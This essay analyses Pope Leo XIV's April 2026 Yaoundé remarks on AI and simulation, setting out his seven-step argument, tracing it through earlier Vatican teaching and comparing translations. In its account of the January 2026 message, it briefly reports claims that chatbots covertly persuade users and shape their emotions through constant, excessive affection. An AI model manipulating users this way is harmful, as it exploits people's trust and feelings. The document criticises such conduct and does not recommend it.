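# Pope Leo XIV's argument that AI replaces reality with its simulation

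## What Leo XIV said in Yaoundé, step by step

On 17 April 2026, Pope Leo XIV addressed students and staff at the Catholic University of Central Africa in Yaoundé, Cameroon. In the two paragraphs about artificial intelligence (AI), he argues that once simulation becomes normal, people judge less well, withdraw into closed circles, feel threatened by those who differ from them, and come to relate to truth differently. Simulation here means, roughly, an artificial stand-in for a person, an event or a piece of knowledge, such as a chatbot that keeps someone company or a fabricated recording of a politician.

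Leo had already touched on this theme in January 2026, when he warned of a "world of mirrors" in a message that the US bishops' conference reported in *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*. He soon returned to it in his encyclical (a formal teaching letter), the Vatican's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), dated 15 May. The Yaoundé passage is very compressed, but it sets out its steps in order, and most of them are claims about how people behave, which a reader without any religious commitment can check.

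### The occasion

Yaoundé was a stop on Leo's eleven-day trip through Algeria, Cameroon, Angola and Equatorial Guinea. That morning he had celebrated Mass in the port city of Douala for about 120,000 people, a fifth of the Vatican's highest forecast, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). In the afternoon he flew back to the capital for the university meeting.

The Catholic bishops of central Africa founded the university in 1989. *Pope tells Catholic university students in Cameroon to 'search for truth'* (Mancini and Tarallo, 2026) reports more than 2,000 students, while *Pope calls for curbing corruption through education at the Catholic University* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports over 8,000 across more than ten campuses. The authorities estimated that day's crowd at 8,000. The rector, Thomas Bienvenu Tchoungui, announced that the hospital under construction would be named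 after Leo and asked the pope to help persuade the state to let the university open a faculty of medicine. Students hoped for scholarships and better buildings.

The Vatican press office published the English text of Leo's speech in *Apostolic Journey of His Holiness Leo XIV* (2026). Only two of its sixteen paragraphs after the greeting are about AI, and together they are a little over two hundred words long. The phrase "artificial intelligence" and the word "simulation" each appear once. Journal du Cameroun described AI and the digital revolution as "a significant portion" of the address, which is fair if one counts the nearby remarks on digital technology and the mining that supplies it.

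Leo begins by describing a university's purpose as the common search for truth. He then turns to conscience, citing the university's motto, "In the service of truth and justice", and arguing that no society flourishes without people whose consciences are formed by truth. After the AI passage, he asks the students to resist emigrating and to use their knowledge to serve their own country, tells the professors to be models of integrity, and calls corruption a scourge from which Africa must free itself. The remark about corruption drew spontaneous cheers, as Mares (2026) reported in *Pope Leo tells African students AI revolution risks changing 'our very relationship'*.

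In this surrounding material, Leo explains some of the words he later uses without explanation in his argument about AI. Discernment, he says, takes shape within conscience, and by it "we freely seek what is true and upright", so the word covers moral judgement as well as the ability to spot a fake. For encounter, he quotes his predecessor Francis on a "culture of encounter" and, through Francis, Benedict XVI's wordplay that truth is *logos* (Greek for word or reason) that creates *dia-logos*, and so communication and communion. On this view, people reach truth partly by talking with one another. Leo does not explain simulation in the rest of the speech.

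Just before the passage, Leo tells young African Catholics not to fear "new things", an echo of Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, and says the university can train "pioneers of a new humanism" for the digital revolution. He is not hostile to technology in general, but he worries that without a demanding education people will mistake passive adaptation for competence and a loss of freedom for progress.

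### The argument in seven premises

Leo opens the passage by observing that AI systems increasingly shape how people think and the social settings they live in. Technical skill is not enough to deal with this, he says. People also need a humanistic education that exposes the economic logic, the built-in biases and the forms of power behind what they perceive. Then comes the argument proper:

1. Designers build digital environments to persuade, and these environments make real encounter seem superfluous.
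2. Simulation becomes the norm.
3. The human capacity for discernment weakens.
4. Social bonds close into self-referential bubbles that no longer expose people to reality.
5. People feel threatened by anyone different and lose the habit of encounter and dialogue.
6. Polarization, conflict, fear and violence spread.
7. What changes is people's relationship with truth, which goes beyond the risk of error.

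Premise 1 adds the word "seem" to the official English text, in which digital interaction goes as far as "rendering a real encounter superfluous". Taken literally, that would mean people no longer need to meet, the opposite of what Leo holds. Immediately afterwards, he reminds the students that they are "real persons" and that creation itself has a body and a breath.

Leo names no product or particular technology, but any concrete version of his argument mainly concerns three kinds of system. A large language model (LLM), the basis of today's chatbots, is an AI system that learns to produce language from vast amounts of text. Engagement ranking orders a social media feed by what software predicts will hold the user's attention. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Evidence about one of these does not automatically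 apply to another, because a ranked feed can consist entirely of genuine photographs of real events, and a chatbot can keep a person company without deceiving anyone about what it is.

### What kind of claim each step is

Leo gives no example, study or statistic for any of this. That is normal for an address of this type, but some of his assertions are much better established than others.

Premise 1 combines a factual claim, a causal claim and a value judgement. The factual claim is that designers build digital environments to persuade, which is easy to believe of a feed funded by advertising and much less so of an online library catalogue. The causal claim is that the resulting interaction crowds out real encounter for users. The value judgement is that digital interaction "neutralized" the otherness of flesh-and-blood people and "reduced" relationships to functional responses, since someone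 who thinks a relationship is a set of useful exchanges would see no reduction.

The official text has no connecting word between premises 1 and 2. A new paragraph starts, "When simulation becomes the norm". Leo does not say how much of our lives simulation must fill before it counts as the norm, or whether it already is. "When" can introduce something that is happening now or something that would happen if a condition were met, and the passage makes sense either way. So the hearer has to supply the step from persuasive design to a world in which simulation is the norm.

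From there to premise 6 the claims are causal, and each could turn out to be false. Leo makes the step from 2 to 3 explicitly, saying that simulation "weakens" discernment. He doesn't say how, and there are at least two possibilities. People might lose practice in judging because a machine does it for them, which would weaken the capacity itself. Or their judgement might stay as good as it was but fail more often because fakes improve.

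The step from 3 to 4 is harder to follow in the English version. Leo does not explain why poorer judgement should make people's social circles close. One possible reason is that a person who can no longer tell which strangers are reliable falls back on the people they already trust. But the influence could just as well run the other way, with closed circles dulling the judgement of those inside them. Leo also gives no reason why living in a bubble should make outsiders look threatening, as premise 5 requires, when it might equally leave people indifferent to them.

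Premise 6 is the most compressed step in the argument. In a single sentence, it goes from people being out of practice at talking with those who differ from them to violence, yet a society can be very polarized and have little violence. Fear also appears twice, as the sense of threat in premise 5 and as one of the results in premise 6. This can be read charitably as a feedback loop in which fear causes separation and separation causes more fear, though Leo does not describe one explicitly.

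Premise 7 differs in kind because its opening words, "What is at stake", make it a judgement about what matters most in the earlier premises. It also includes the claim that people's relationship with truth changes. Benedict's wordplay suggests a more direct argument for this claim. If people seek truth partly through dialogue, then losing the habit of dialogue (premise 5) already changes their relationship with truth, whether or not violence follows. On this reading, premise 7 could hold even if premise 6 fails.

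In the following paragraph, Leo draws his practical conclusion, which is about education and does not include a ban or regulation. He says the Catholic university has a responsibility "of the highest order" because it forms minds capable of discernment and prepares future leaders and officials.

### What changes between the languages

The English text is probably a translation. O'Reilly quotes Leo's spoken remarks on corruption in wording that differs from the official English throughout, as it would if someone had translated them afresh. The Vatican's Arabic version, *كلمة قداسة البابا لاون الرّابع عشر في اللقاء مع العالَم الأكاديميّ* (2026), cites the English theologian John Henry Newman from a French edition. Both details fit a French original, and French is one of Cameroon's two official languages.

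The versions differ in their logic at the point where the argument looks weakest. In English, social bonds close "as a result" of weakened discernment. The Arabic text joins the two with a plain "and": when simulation becomes the rule, the capacity for discernment shrinks and social bonds close. The Croatian translation, *Susret sa sveučilišnim svijetom* (2026), does the same, though it counts for less because it shortens the passage elsewhere. Still, a translator who splits a long sentence in two can easily add a connective that the original did not have. If that happened in the English, simulation has two parallel effects, and premise 4 follows from premise 2 without premise 3. The argument would then be stronger, because evidence that AI leaves people's judgement intact would not by itself refute the claim that simulation leads to bubbles.

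Two other versions also make a weaker claim about bubbles. In the official English, people come "to live within bubbles". In the Arabic they live *as though* inside bubbles, and *Pope at Catholic University* (Rogacin, 2026), an English version of a Polish report by the Vatican's news service, likewise has "as if in bubbles". A simile needs less proof than a literal claim that people never meet an outside view. Both versions also list the sense of threat and the lost habit of dialogue one after the other, while the official English can be read to mean that the first causes the second.

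The versions agree on premise 7. The English has a "transformation in our very relationship with truth", the Arabic uses an equivalent word, and the Croatian has "change". None mentions a loss. Leo plainly thinks the change is for the worse, but he does not claim that people stop caring about truth or can no longer reach it.

### The sentence about replacing reality

The best-known line from the speech is not in the official English text. The French news agency AFP quoted Leo as saying that the challenge of these systems is greater than it appears, because it concerns "the gradual replacement of reality by its simulation". Broadcasters in several countries ran the report, including South Africa's eNCA in *Pope slams AI abuse after Trump's Jesus post*. *Fifth Day of Pope Leo XIV in Africa* (2026), a report from the Diocese of Buea in Cameroon, has nearly the same wording, with "progressive"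 instead of "gradual".

AFP is unlikely to have made the sentence up. Its next two quoted sentences match the official English word for word, apart from British spelling, so its reporters evidently had that text or something very close to it, and took the extra sentence from somewhere else. The diocese's other quotations differ from the official English throughout. For example, it says a society cannot "thrive" where the Vatican has "flourish", and calls the search for truth "shared" where the Vatican has "common". Its writer seems to have been translating from another language. "Gradual" and "progressive" are the words one would expect from two people translating the French *progressif*. The sentence would also fit well just before "When simulation becomes the norm", since the official text doesn't introduce the idea of simulation before that point.

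The Croatian version, however, does not have this sentence before "When simulation becomes the norm", though it leaves out other sentences as well. Catholic news reports that quote the passage at length, including those by Mares and by Mancini and Tarallo, also omit it. But they use the official English version, so they are not independent evidence of what Leo said aloud.

That leaves several explanations. Leo may have spoken the sentence and the English translation dropped it. It may have been in an advance copy, and he or an editor cut it. He may have added it on the spot. We can't tell which from the English sources alone; we would need a recording or a comparison with the French and Italian texts. Until then, the official text is the safer basis for judging the argument. Its claim is also more modest. In AFP's sentence, simulation is already replacing reality, whereas the official passage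 describes what follows when simulation becomes the norm. A reader who finds the first claim overblown would still need to answer the second.

AFP's selection of quotes also obscures the pope's reasoning, whatever the origin of the sentence. In the eNCA version, only the reporters' attribution separates the line about replacing reality from "In this way, polarisation, conflict, fear and violence spread". In the official text, "in this way" refers to weakened discernment, closed bubbles and the sense of threat (premises 3 to 5). AFP's readers saw none of these premises, so the pope appeared to think that artificial images lead straight to violence, which is a much odder position than the one he took.

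The Associated Press paraphrased more of the argument. Its report in Newsday opened with emigration and corruption and turned to AI last, explaining that as digital environments replace human encounters, people resort to bubbles in which polarization and fear can spread. The report left out discernment and simulation. In Italy, Spuntoni's *Leone XIV in Camerun* (2026) counted the speech among the most profound of the trip and quoted it at length on conscience, but omitted the passage on AI.

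The news coverage also changed the target of Leo's criticism. AFP tied the speech to an AI-generated picture that Donald Trump had posted, apparently of himself as Jesus, and eNCA's title uses the phrase "AI abuse". The Nigerian version, Channels Television's *Pope Condemns Use Of AI To Fuel 'Polarisation, Conflict, Fear and Violence'* (2026), reports that Leo condemned people who use AI to stir up hatred. The official passage mentions no such people and is about ordinary digital surroundings, which on Leo's account would have these effects even if nobody using them meant any harm.

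## Where the argument comes from in earlier Vatican teaching

In his Yaoundé speech, Leo cites no earlier church text on AI. The official text, Leo XIV's *Meeting with university students and staff* (2026), cites Newman, John Paul II and Francis, but only on universities, faith and truth. The two paragraphs on AI cite only Paul's Letter to the Romans. Tracing Leo's premises to earlier Vatican teaching therefore means comparing ideas and wording. Such comparisons can show that an idea was already current in the Vatican, but seldom that Leo or his drafters took it from a particular passage.

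Most of the ideas were already in circulation. Benedict XVI and Francis had stated rough versions of about half the premises before ChatGPT existed. Leo's original contribution in the speech is mostly the order in which he connects them.

The earlier documents differ in authority, and none of them defines a dogma. An encyclical is the most solemn form of ordinary papal teaching, and an apostolic exhortation ranks a little below it. A note from a Vatican department (a dicastery) has the department's own authority, and more if the pope approves it. Messages for annual church days and speeches to visiting groups, which popes produce in great numbers, have the least authority.

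The Second Vatican Council (1962–65) also told Catholics to consider how often a pope repeats a teaching. Leo's views on AI therefore gained weight with his encyclical, which the Vatican released on 25 May 2026 (Axios, *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity*, 2026). But repeating a claim about what recommendation algorithms do to their users adds no evidence for it. The church claims special authority on faith and morals, not on media research, so Catholics are in much the same position as anyone else when judging such claims.

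### Before the chatbots

The earliest of these texts, *Social Networks* (2013), is also the most optimistic. It was Benedict XVI's message for that year's World Communications Day, released in January, a few weeks before he resigned. It describes social media as a new "agora", a public square where links could grow into friendships. Archbishop Claudio Maria Celli, who presented the message to the press, called its assessment positive but not naive, according to the Vatican Information Service's *Pope Assesses Social Media Positively* (2013).

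Part of premise 1 already appears in Benedict. He worries that popularity online often depends on celebrity or "strategies of persuasion" instead of argument, and that too much information drowns out reason. But he is thinking of persuasion by users and does not suggest that companies design the networks to persuade, whereas Leo argues that they do. Benedict also calls for "attentive discernment", which he treats as an ability people have and should use, while Leo fears they are losing it.

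Benedict disagrees with Leo on two points. He says that the digital environment is part of daily life, not a parallel world. He also reports that contacts first made online lead many people to meet in person, find community and even go on pilgrimages, and that isolated Christians find companions in their faith. One could reconcile the two popes on chatbots, since the networks of 2013 connected people with other people, while a chatbot need not lead its user to anyone. But Leo's claim covers "digital environments" in general, so Benedict's examples still count against it.

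Francis was more pessimistic from the start. In *Evangelii Gaudium*, his apostolic exhortation of November 2013, he complained that many people want relationships through screens and systems they can turn "on and off on command". He contrasted this with the "risk of a face-to-face encounter" with someone whose pain and pleas challenge us. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the departmental note on AI discussed below, quotes the passage at length. The passage is a much closer precursor to premise 1 than anything in Benedict, because Francis objects to the control that the technology gives users over other people's presence.

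Later in the same exhortation (paragraphs 231–233), Francis states the principle that realities are more important than ideas. He argues that it is dangerous to live among words, images and rhetoric detached from reality, and illustrates this with an example from Plato's *Gorgias*, in which cosmetics replace real care for the body. This is perhaps the closest that papal teaching before AI comes to a general worry about simulation. But Francis was criticizing political and religious leaders who cannot understand why nobody follows their well-reasoned plans. An idea detached from reality is also still meant to describe it, whereas a companion chatbot need not be meant to describe anything. Leo can therefore use the principle to rank reality above its substitutes, but not to explain how the substitutes do harm.

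Francis describes online bubbles in *Fratelli Tutti*, his encyclical of October 2020. He writes that many platforms bring together people who think alike and shield them from debate, and that these closed circuits help to spread false information and stir up prejudice and hate. He had already made the point in a 2019 exhortation, quoting a synod of bishops from the year before. Leo's "self-referential circuits" may well descend from this remark, but the synod describes a different order of cause and effect, in which the closed circle comes first and bad information spreads inside it.

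Two paragraphs later, Francis says that wisdom demands an encounter with reality, but that people online can delete whatever and whomever they find disagreeable, until they live in a virtual circle that isolates them from the world around them. This isolation requires neither lies nor simulation, since everyone left in the circle may be a real person with sincere opinions.

*Fratelli Tutti* also has early versions of premises 5 and 7. Francis observes that closed and intolerant attitudes are increasing even as distances shrink, though he doesn't treat technology as the only cause. In paragraph 50 he says that people can seek the truth together, in relaxed conversation or passionate debate. Benedict's wordplay, which Leo quotes in Yaoundé, expresses the same idea. It explains why a pope would think the loss of dialogue harms the search for truth as well as good manners.

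### Francis on AI in 2024

Francis made three notable statements on AI in 2024: a message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January, a message for World Communications Day on 24 January, and a speech to the G7 leaders in June. In the World Day of Peace message, he asked that education about AI aim above all at critical thinking. Leo took up this request in Yaoundé, where his practical conclusion was that universities must form people capable of discernment. In the G7 speech, Francis warned that AI could legitimize fake news and undermine "the educational process itself". This warning complicates Leo's conclusion, because AI may already be undermining the universities he relies on to address the problem.

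Francis's 2024 communications message, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, matters most for Leo's argument. In it, Francis discusses deepfakes and mentions that he has been the object of one. A fake photograph of him in a white puffer coat had fooled many people the year before. He says the "technology of simulation" behind deepfake programs can be useful in certain fields but becomes perverse when it distorts "our relationship with others and with reality".

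Leo also criticizes simulation under a certain condition, but his condition is that it "becomes the norm", whereas Francis's is that it distorts something. Leo's wording seems to concern how much simulation there is. One could apply Francis's test case by case and approve a flight simulator or a labelled reconstruction of a battle, but it is less obvious how to apply Leo's test to any single product.

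In the rest of the message, Francis warns that the digital revolution may imprison people in "echo chambers", and he wants regulation to stop the misuse of AI for polarizing public opinion or producing groupthink. He assumes here that somebody is misusing the technology, and he speaks of instruments "in the wrong hands". But he also says that representing reality as "big data", however useful to machines, entails a substantial loss of the truth of things. On his account, the data could be perfectly accurate and still lack the contact with bodies, faces and particular histories that gives information its meaning. By early 2024 Francis had two separate worries, one about falsehood and one about a correct but impoverished picture of the world, and he did not say how they were connected.

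### *Antiqua et Nova*

A year later the Vatican brought these scattered remarks together in *Antiqua et Nova*. Its doctrinal office (the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith) and its department for culture and education jointly issued the note on 28 January 2025, two weeks after Francis had approved it and ordered its publication. The ethicist Alexander Filipović, in a paper also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes it as a summary of what popes and Vatican bodies had already said about AI. *AI and the Vatican* points out that the doctrinal office usually publishes notes to correct errors or reaffirm contested teachings, and this one does neither. One of its four signatories, Paul Tighe, had helped present Benedict's upbeat message to the press in 2013, so the change of tone since then does not simply reflect a change of staff.

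The first third of the note's 117 paragraphs is about what intelligence is. The dicasteries argue that AI researchers use the word functionally, calling a machine intelligent if it produces the responses we associate with the human intellect, however it produces them. The note takes the Turing test as the model of this approach. In the dicasteries' view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person. Following Thomas Aquinas, they distinguish reason, which works through an argument, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly, and they add that people exercise both through a body and in the company of others. They say that people can learn from an illness, an embrace or a sunset, and that a device working only with data cannot. They conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it.

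This supplies a reason, which Leo's speech needs but does not give, to think that a perfect imitation of a person's outward behaviour would still leave something out. In a footnote, the dicasteries say that even a future system that seemed truly intelligent would remain functional in nature, a claim that no achievement by an AI system could refute. For the same reason, it will not persuade readers who think that understanding is the ability to respond well in any situation. They will say that the note rules out machine understanding by definition. The text is also slightly inconsistent, because it says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment or establish authentic relationships, as if a later model might.

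Paragraphs 56 to 63 apply this to relationships. The dicasteries argue that people look for truth by exchanging what they have found, which requires encounters between individuals with their own histories and convictions. AI could help connect people, but it could also hinder a "true encounter with reality" and leave them isolated. Children who get used to chatbots may come to treat people transactionally and see a teacher as a dispenser of information. AI can simulate an empathetic reply, but it lacks empathy, which involves recognizing another person's uniqueness and even the meaning of their silences.

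The note calls it a grave ethical violation to pass off an AI as a person for fraudulent purposes. But the main objection in paragraph 63 would apply even to someone who knows they are talking to an AI. It is that human beings need authentic relationships, and AI "can only simulate them". The note warns that people who replace relationships with God and others with interactions with technology risk ending up with a "lifeless image". The two Bible passages cited here (Psalm 106 and Romans 1) are about idolatry, in which people exchange God for an image they have made. The sentence in the AFP report about reality giving way to its simulation, whoever wrote it, describes the same kind of exchange.

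The paragraphs on misinformation come later, under a separate heading, and they go step by step. Paragraph 85 allows that AI can help people find sound sources. Paragraph 86 deals with falsehood that nobody intends, as when a system "hallucinates" a plausible but false answer, and 87 with deliberate falsehood such as deepfakes. Paragraph 88 turns to society as a whole, and it contains the nearest thing in the note to Leo's causal chain:

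- Fake media distort people's relationship with others and with reality, and can gradually undermine the foundations of society.
- Misinformation, even when it spreads unintentionally, fuels political polarization and unrest.
- When society becomes indifferent to the truth, groups construct their own versions of "facts", and the ties between them weaken.
- Deepfakes lead people "to question everything", false content erodes trust in what they see and hear, and polarization and conflict "will only grow".

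The last step combines two opposite harms. People may believe fakes, or they may stop believing genuine recordings because fakes exist. The dicasteries treat the second harm as at least as serious as the first, which fits much of researchers' later concern about deepfakes. They also become more confident over the course of the paragraph, moving from what fake media "can" do to what "will" happen. The notes to paragraphs 85 to 89 cite only church documents. That is normal for a Vatican text, but it leaves the prediction with no more empirical support here than Leo gives it in Yaoundé.

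Paragraph 88 of the note quotes Francis's 2024 message for its phrase about our relationship with others and with reality. Francis wrote that the technology of simulation distorts that relationship, while the note attributes the distortion to "AI-generated fake media". The change is not large, since Francis had just been discussing deepfakes, but it narrows his remark to false content.

Leo's vocabulary for premise 7 also comes from the note. It has a section headed "Relationship with the Truth", and it later says that human beings, not machines, stand in a relationship with truth and goodness, guided by conscience. In this usage, everyone has such a relationship by nature, because the desire for truth is innate. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 88, which describes a society "indifferent to the truth". A footnote to that paragraph quotes John Paul II saying that people *cannot* be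 genuinely indifferent to whether what they know is true. Leo's word in Yaoundé, "transformation", avoids the difficulty, because an innate desire could survive while people changed how they acted on it.

### Leo before Yaoundé

In June 2025, the month after his election, Leo sent a message to a Vatican conference on AI and corporate governance. He urged people to stay open "to truth and beauty" and said that wisdom has more to do with recognizing the meaning of life than with the availability of data, according to El Cronista's *El Papa León XIV recuerda a Francisco*.

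Leo XIV returned to this in December, speaking to an alliance of Catholic research universities. In *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference* (2025), he says that AI brings changes affecting "critical thinking, discernment, learning and interpersonal relationships", and he expresses serious concerns about its "possible repercussions" on humanity's openness to truth. Premises 3, 5 and 7 all appear here, but he does not say that any of them leads to another. He is also more tentative than he would be in Yaoundé four months later.

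Leo XIV makes the causal claims in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for World Communications Day, dated 24 January 2026. He begins by listing what AI systems simulate: voices and faces, wisdom and knowledge, consciousness and responsibility, empathy and friendship. No earlier papal text on AI had used the word so broadly. He says that by simulating these things, AI interferes with the supply of information and encroaches on human relationships, which he regards as the deeper level of communication.

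In the first main part of the message, on thinking, Leo says that algorithms that maximize engagement reward quick emotion and penalize the slower effort to understand. They group people into "bubbles of easy consensus and easy outrage", which reduces their ability to listen and think critically and increases polarization. He says that uncritical reliance on AI as an all-knowing friend or "oracle" makes this worse. Leo also says there has long been "abundant evidence" about these algorithms, a stronger claim than he makes in Yaoundé, but he cites none of it. The message's only footnote is to the fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa.

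The second part is about simulated relationships and simulated events. Leo says that chatbots are good at covert persuasion, and that they can shape people's emotional states because they are always available and excessively affectionate. People who replace other people with chatbots, he says, surround themselves with "a world of mirrors" in which everything is made "in our image and likeness". God says this of humanity in Genesis, but Leo uses it to describe a user whose machine reflects his own thoughts back at him, and who therefore misses the chance to meet people "who are always different from ourselves". He says that substituting chatbots for people also damages the social, cultural and political fabric of society.

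He turns to fabricated content only after this. He says AI can deceive us by making up parallel "realities" and usurping people's faces and voices, and that systems that present statistical probability as knowledge offer at best approximations of the truth. When people also fail to check sources and on-the-scene reporting declines, this can produce mistrust, confusion and insecurity.

This message was probably the main model for the speech. In January, Leo asked for humanistic education so that people understand how algorithms "shape our perception of reality", how AI biases work, and what economic principles drive the industry. The call for humanistic education at the start of the Yaoundé passage repeats the quoted phrase and otherwise reads like a condensed version of the same list. The message may also be relevant to the disputed AFP sentence. In the version Channels Television quotes,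 the sentence begins with a denial that the challenge is just about using new technologies, and in January Leo had called the challenge "not technological, but anthropological". The resemblance does not prove that he said the sentence, but it would have been in character.

### What Yaoundé adds

Set against the seven premises, the earlier texts line up as follows.

| Premise in Yaoundé | Early version | Closest version before the speech |
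|---|---|---|
| 1. Persuasive design makes encounter seem superfluous | Benedict XVI on persuasion; Francis, *Evangelii Gaudium*, on relationships by screen | Leo XIV, January 2026: persuasive chatbots take the place of other people |
| 2. Simulation becomes the norm | Francis: simulation is perverse when it distorts | Leo XIV, January 2026: reality is harder to tell from fiction |
| 3. Discernment weakens | *Antiqua et Nova*: students may lose independent skills | Leo XIV, January 2026: bubbles and reliance on AI erode thinking |
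| 4. Bonds close into bubbles | Francis, *Fratelli Tutti*: closed circuits | Leo XIV, January 2026: algorithms group people into bubbles |
| 5. People feel threatened and lose the habit of dialogue | Francis, *Fratelli Tutti*: intolerance is on the rise | Leo XIV, January 2026, on lost encounter only |
| 6. Polarization, conflict, fear and violence spread | Francis, *Fratelli Tutti*: prejudice and hate | *Antiqua et Nova*: polarization, unrest and conflict |
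| 7. The relationship with truth changes | *Antiqua et Nova*: the relationship belongs to human nature | Leo XIV, December 2025: openness to truth may suffer |

Paragraph 88 of *Antiqua et Nova*, where the note explains polarization, traces the problem to false content. Its whole argument depends on fakes, misinformation and "widespread deception". Leo's two paragraphs from Yaoundé trace the problem to simulation itself, even when nobody is deceived. They begin with the way people interact online and do not mention lies or fakes. When Leo does bring up error, he says that what is at stake is "not merely" error.

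The summary doesn't fit the whole note, because paragraph 63 already objects to simulated relationships whether or not they fool anybody. But the note doesn't connect that objection to politics. It discusses lonely chatbot users, who may become isolated and dissatisfied, in a different chapter from the misinformed public, which may become polarized. The January 2026 image of a "world of mirrors" connects the two concerns by attributing the political damage to the substitution of machines for people. The turning point was therefore January 2026, and Yaoundé followed it.

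Leo never says that he means simulation without deception, so this is also an inference, and nothing in the passage rules out taking "simulation" to mean deepfakes. The inference is still reasonable, because the sentence about simulation comes directly after a paragraph on optimized interaction and neglected flesh-and-blood people. Leo also concedes that error is one of the risks when he says "not merely the risk of error." The most natural reading is that deception can start the process but is not required.

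The order of the steps in the Yaoundé speech is newer than the starting point. In the January message, an algorithm sorts people into bubbles, and life in the bubble weakens their thinking. *Fratelli Tutti* also puts the closed circuit first. The English text of the Yaoundé speech reverses this order, so that weakened discernment produces the bubbles, and it does not mention the sorting algorithm. This makes the argument harder to defend, because it is easier to see how a ranked feed would group like-minded people together than how poor judgement would. Leo may have assumed the January mechanism and had no room to include it, or the reversal may be an accident of the English translation. Either way, evidence that feeds create bubbles would support the January claim directly but the Yaoundé claim only indirectly.

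The sense of threat in premise 5 is a new step in the argument. Francis had noticed intolerance, and the synod had connected closed circuits with hate, but nobody had said in the AI texts that people come to fear those who are different because they no longer meet them. Ending the argument in violence is also new. The January message goes only as far as polarization and damage to the social fabric, and *Antiqua et Nova* only as far as conflict and unrest. Leo may have gone further because he was speaking in a country with an armed separatist conflict in its English-speaking regions, though he doesn't mention the conflict in this passage.

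The Yaoundé paragraphs also leave out some of the earlier teaching. Francis had allowed that simulation has legitimate uses. The dicasteries had said that AI could contribute to people's growth if it helped them form genuine connections with each other. In January, Leo himself proposed an "alliance" with these tools, asked for clear labels on AI-generated content and suggested that regulation could protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots. He also said the task was to guide digital innovation, not to stop it. The Yaoundé paragraphs, three months later, mention no good use of AI and no remedy except education.

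## What "simulation" means and when it replaces reality

Leo never defines "simulation", but the simulated things he lists in his January message range from voices to friendship, so he clearly means more than fake videos.

Leo's examples fit a definition of simulation as an artificial stand-in that performs the outward function of a person, an event or a piece of knowledge without being one. A chatbot that comforts someone after a bereavement writes what a friend would write. A fabricated recording of a minister taking a bribe convinces people that the minister took one, as a real recording would.

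Representation, fiction, imitation, deception and virtual reality are related to simulation, but they need not involve replacing anything. A representation is about something, as a map of Douala shows a driver where the port is without doing the port's work. In fiction, people imagine things that they know someone made up. An imitation copies some features of an original but may not do its job. An impressionist, for example, can copy the pope's voice without taking on his duties. Deception depends on what people believe, so a simulation deceives only those who mistake it for the real thing. Virtual reality is a computer-generated setting that people can look around and act in, and two colleagues who meet there through headsets have really met.

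An object's category can depend on how it is used. An AI-generated picture of a flood is an illustration in a geography textbook but a simulated event when someone posts it as news.

### Persons, events and knowledge

With a simulated person, what is missing is somebody on the other side. With a simulated event, it is the event.

Whether AI simulates knowledge is a harder question. In January, Leo XIV objected to systems that "present statistical probability as knowledge", yet a correct answer from a chatbot is still a real answer. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol, gets the right figure and checks it now knows it. A valid proof is likewise valid regardless of who or what wrote it. The chatbot more plausibly simulates an expert, meaning somebody who has looked into the matter and whom others can hold responsible for a mistake. Much of the complaint about simulated knowledge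 is therefore about simulated persons, and the rest is about errors, which human experts also make.

A simulation replaces the real thing only when it takes a place that the real thing would otherwise have had. A widower who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning, when none of his friends would pick up the phone, is adding to the conversations he has with them. If he then stops calling them during the day, the chatbot has replaced those calls. In *Magnifica humanitas* (paragraph 100), Leo worries about a further stage, in which people "gradually lose the very desire to form genuine human connections". The widower would then no longer notice that anything was missing.

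### Baudrillard and Boorstin

The French sociologist Jean Baudrillard gave simulation its best-known theory in *Simulacra and Simulation* (1981). He starts from the difference between pretending and simulating. A man who pretends to be ill can simply stay in bed, but a man who simulates an illness produces some of its symptoms. Pretence leaves the difference between sick and well intact, whereas the simulator has real symptoms, and his doctor can no longer say with confidence which he is. Baudrillard then describes four stages through which an image can pass:

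1. It reflects a basic reality, as a faithful portrait does.
2. It masks and distorts a basic reality, as a retouched propaganda photograph does.
3. It masks the *absence* of a basic reality. Baudrillard's example is Disneyland, whose obvious make-believe, he says, persuades visitors that the America outside is real.
4. It has no relation to any reality and is a pure "simulacrum", a copy without an original. An AI-generated influencer with a face, a wardrobe and holiday photographs is a fair modern example.

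Most public worry about AI concerns Baudrillard's second stage, where a fake distorts something that really exists. Leo's fear of bonds that close in on themselves is nearer to the fourth. But Baudrillard gives no test for when a society has reached that stage. He also thinks there is no longer a solid reality to go back to, a view that a pope can hardly share. He even suggests that the iconoclasts destroyed religious images because they suspected that the images had no God behind them.

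The American historian Daniel Boorstin had a more modest idea. In *The Image* (1962) he defined a pseudo-event as one that somebody plans mainly so that the media will report it. Its relation to the underlying reality is ambiguous, and it usually works as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a hotel seeking prestige celebrates its thirtieth anniversary with a committee of prominent citizens. The party makes the hotel look like a distinguished institution, and the coverage helps to make it one. Boorstin regards a pseudo-event as an ambiguous truth, unlike propaganda, which he regards as an appealing falsehood. The party is a real event, not a simulated one, but Boorstin argues that real events can also make people lose sight of what matters.

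No evidence shows that Leo draws on either of them. He names neither in the speech or the January message, though he quotes the secular writers Hannah Arendt, Viktor Frankl and J.R.R. Tolkien in the encyclical. The case for Baudrillard rests on resemblance. Hawkins (2026), in *The Pope on Bauldrillard*, finds the phrase "self-referential circuits" "almost uncannily Baudrillardian". But Leo could have assembled it from Vatican vocabulary, since Francis often criticized a "self-referential" church and wrote about closed circuits in *Fratelli Tutti*. The sentence that AFP reported, about reality giving way to its simulation, is closer to Baudrillard, who wrote of "substituting the signs of the real for the real". However, that sentence is missing from the official English text, and one parallel would be weak evidence even if Leo did say it.

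Other influences are better documented. In 2010 Benedict XVI, one of Leo's predecessors, warned that the image "can also become independent from reality" and that this might make people indifferent to real life, according to Marketplace's *Pope fears technology destroys reality* (2010). This warning is closer to Baudrillard's fourth stage than anything in the official Yaoundé text.

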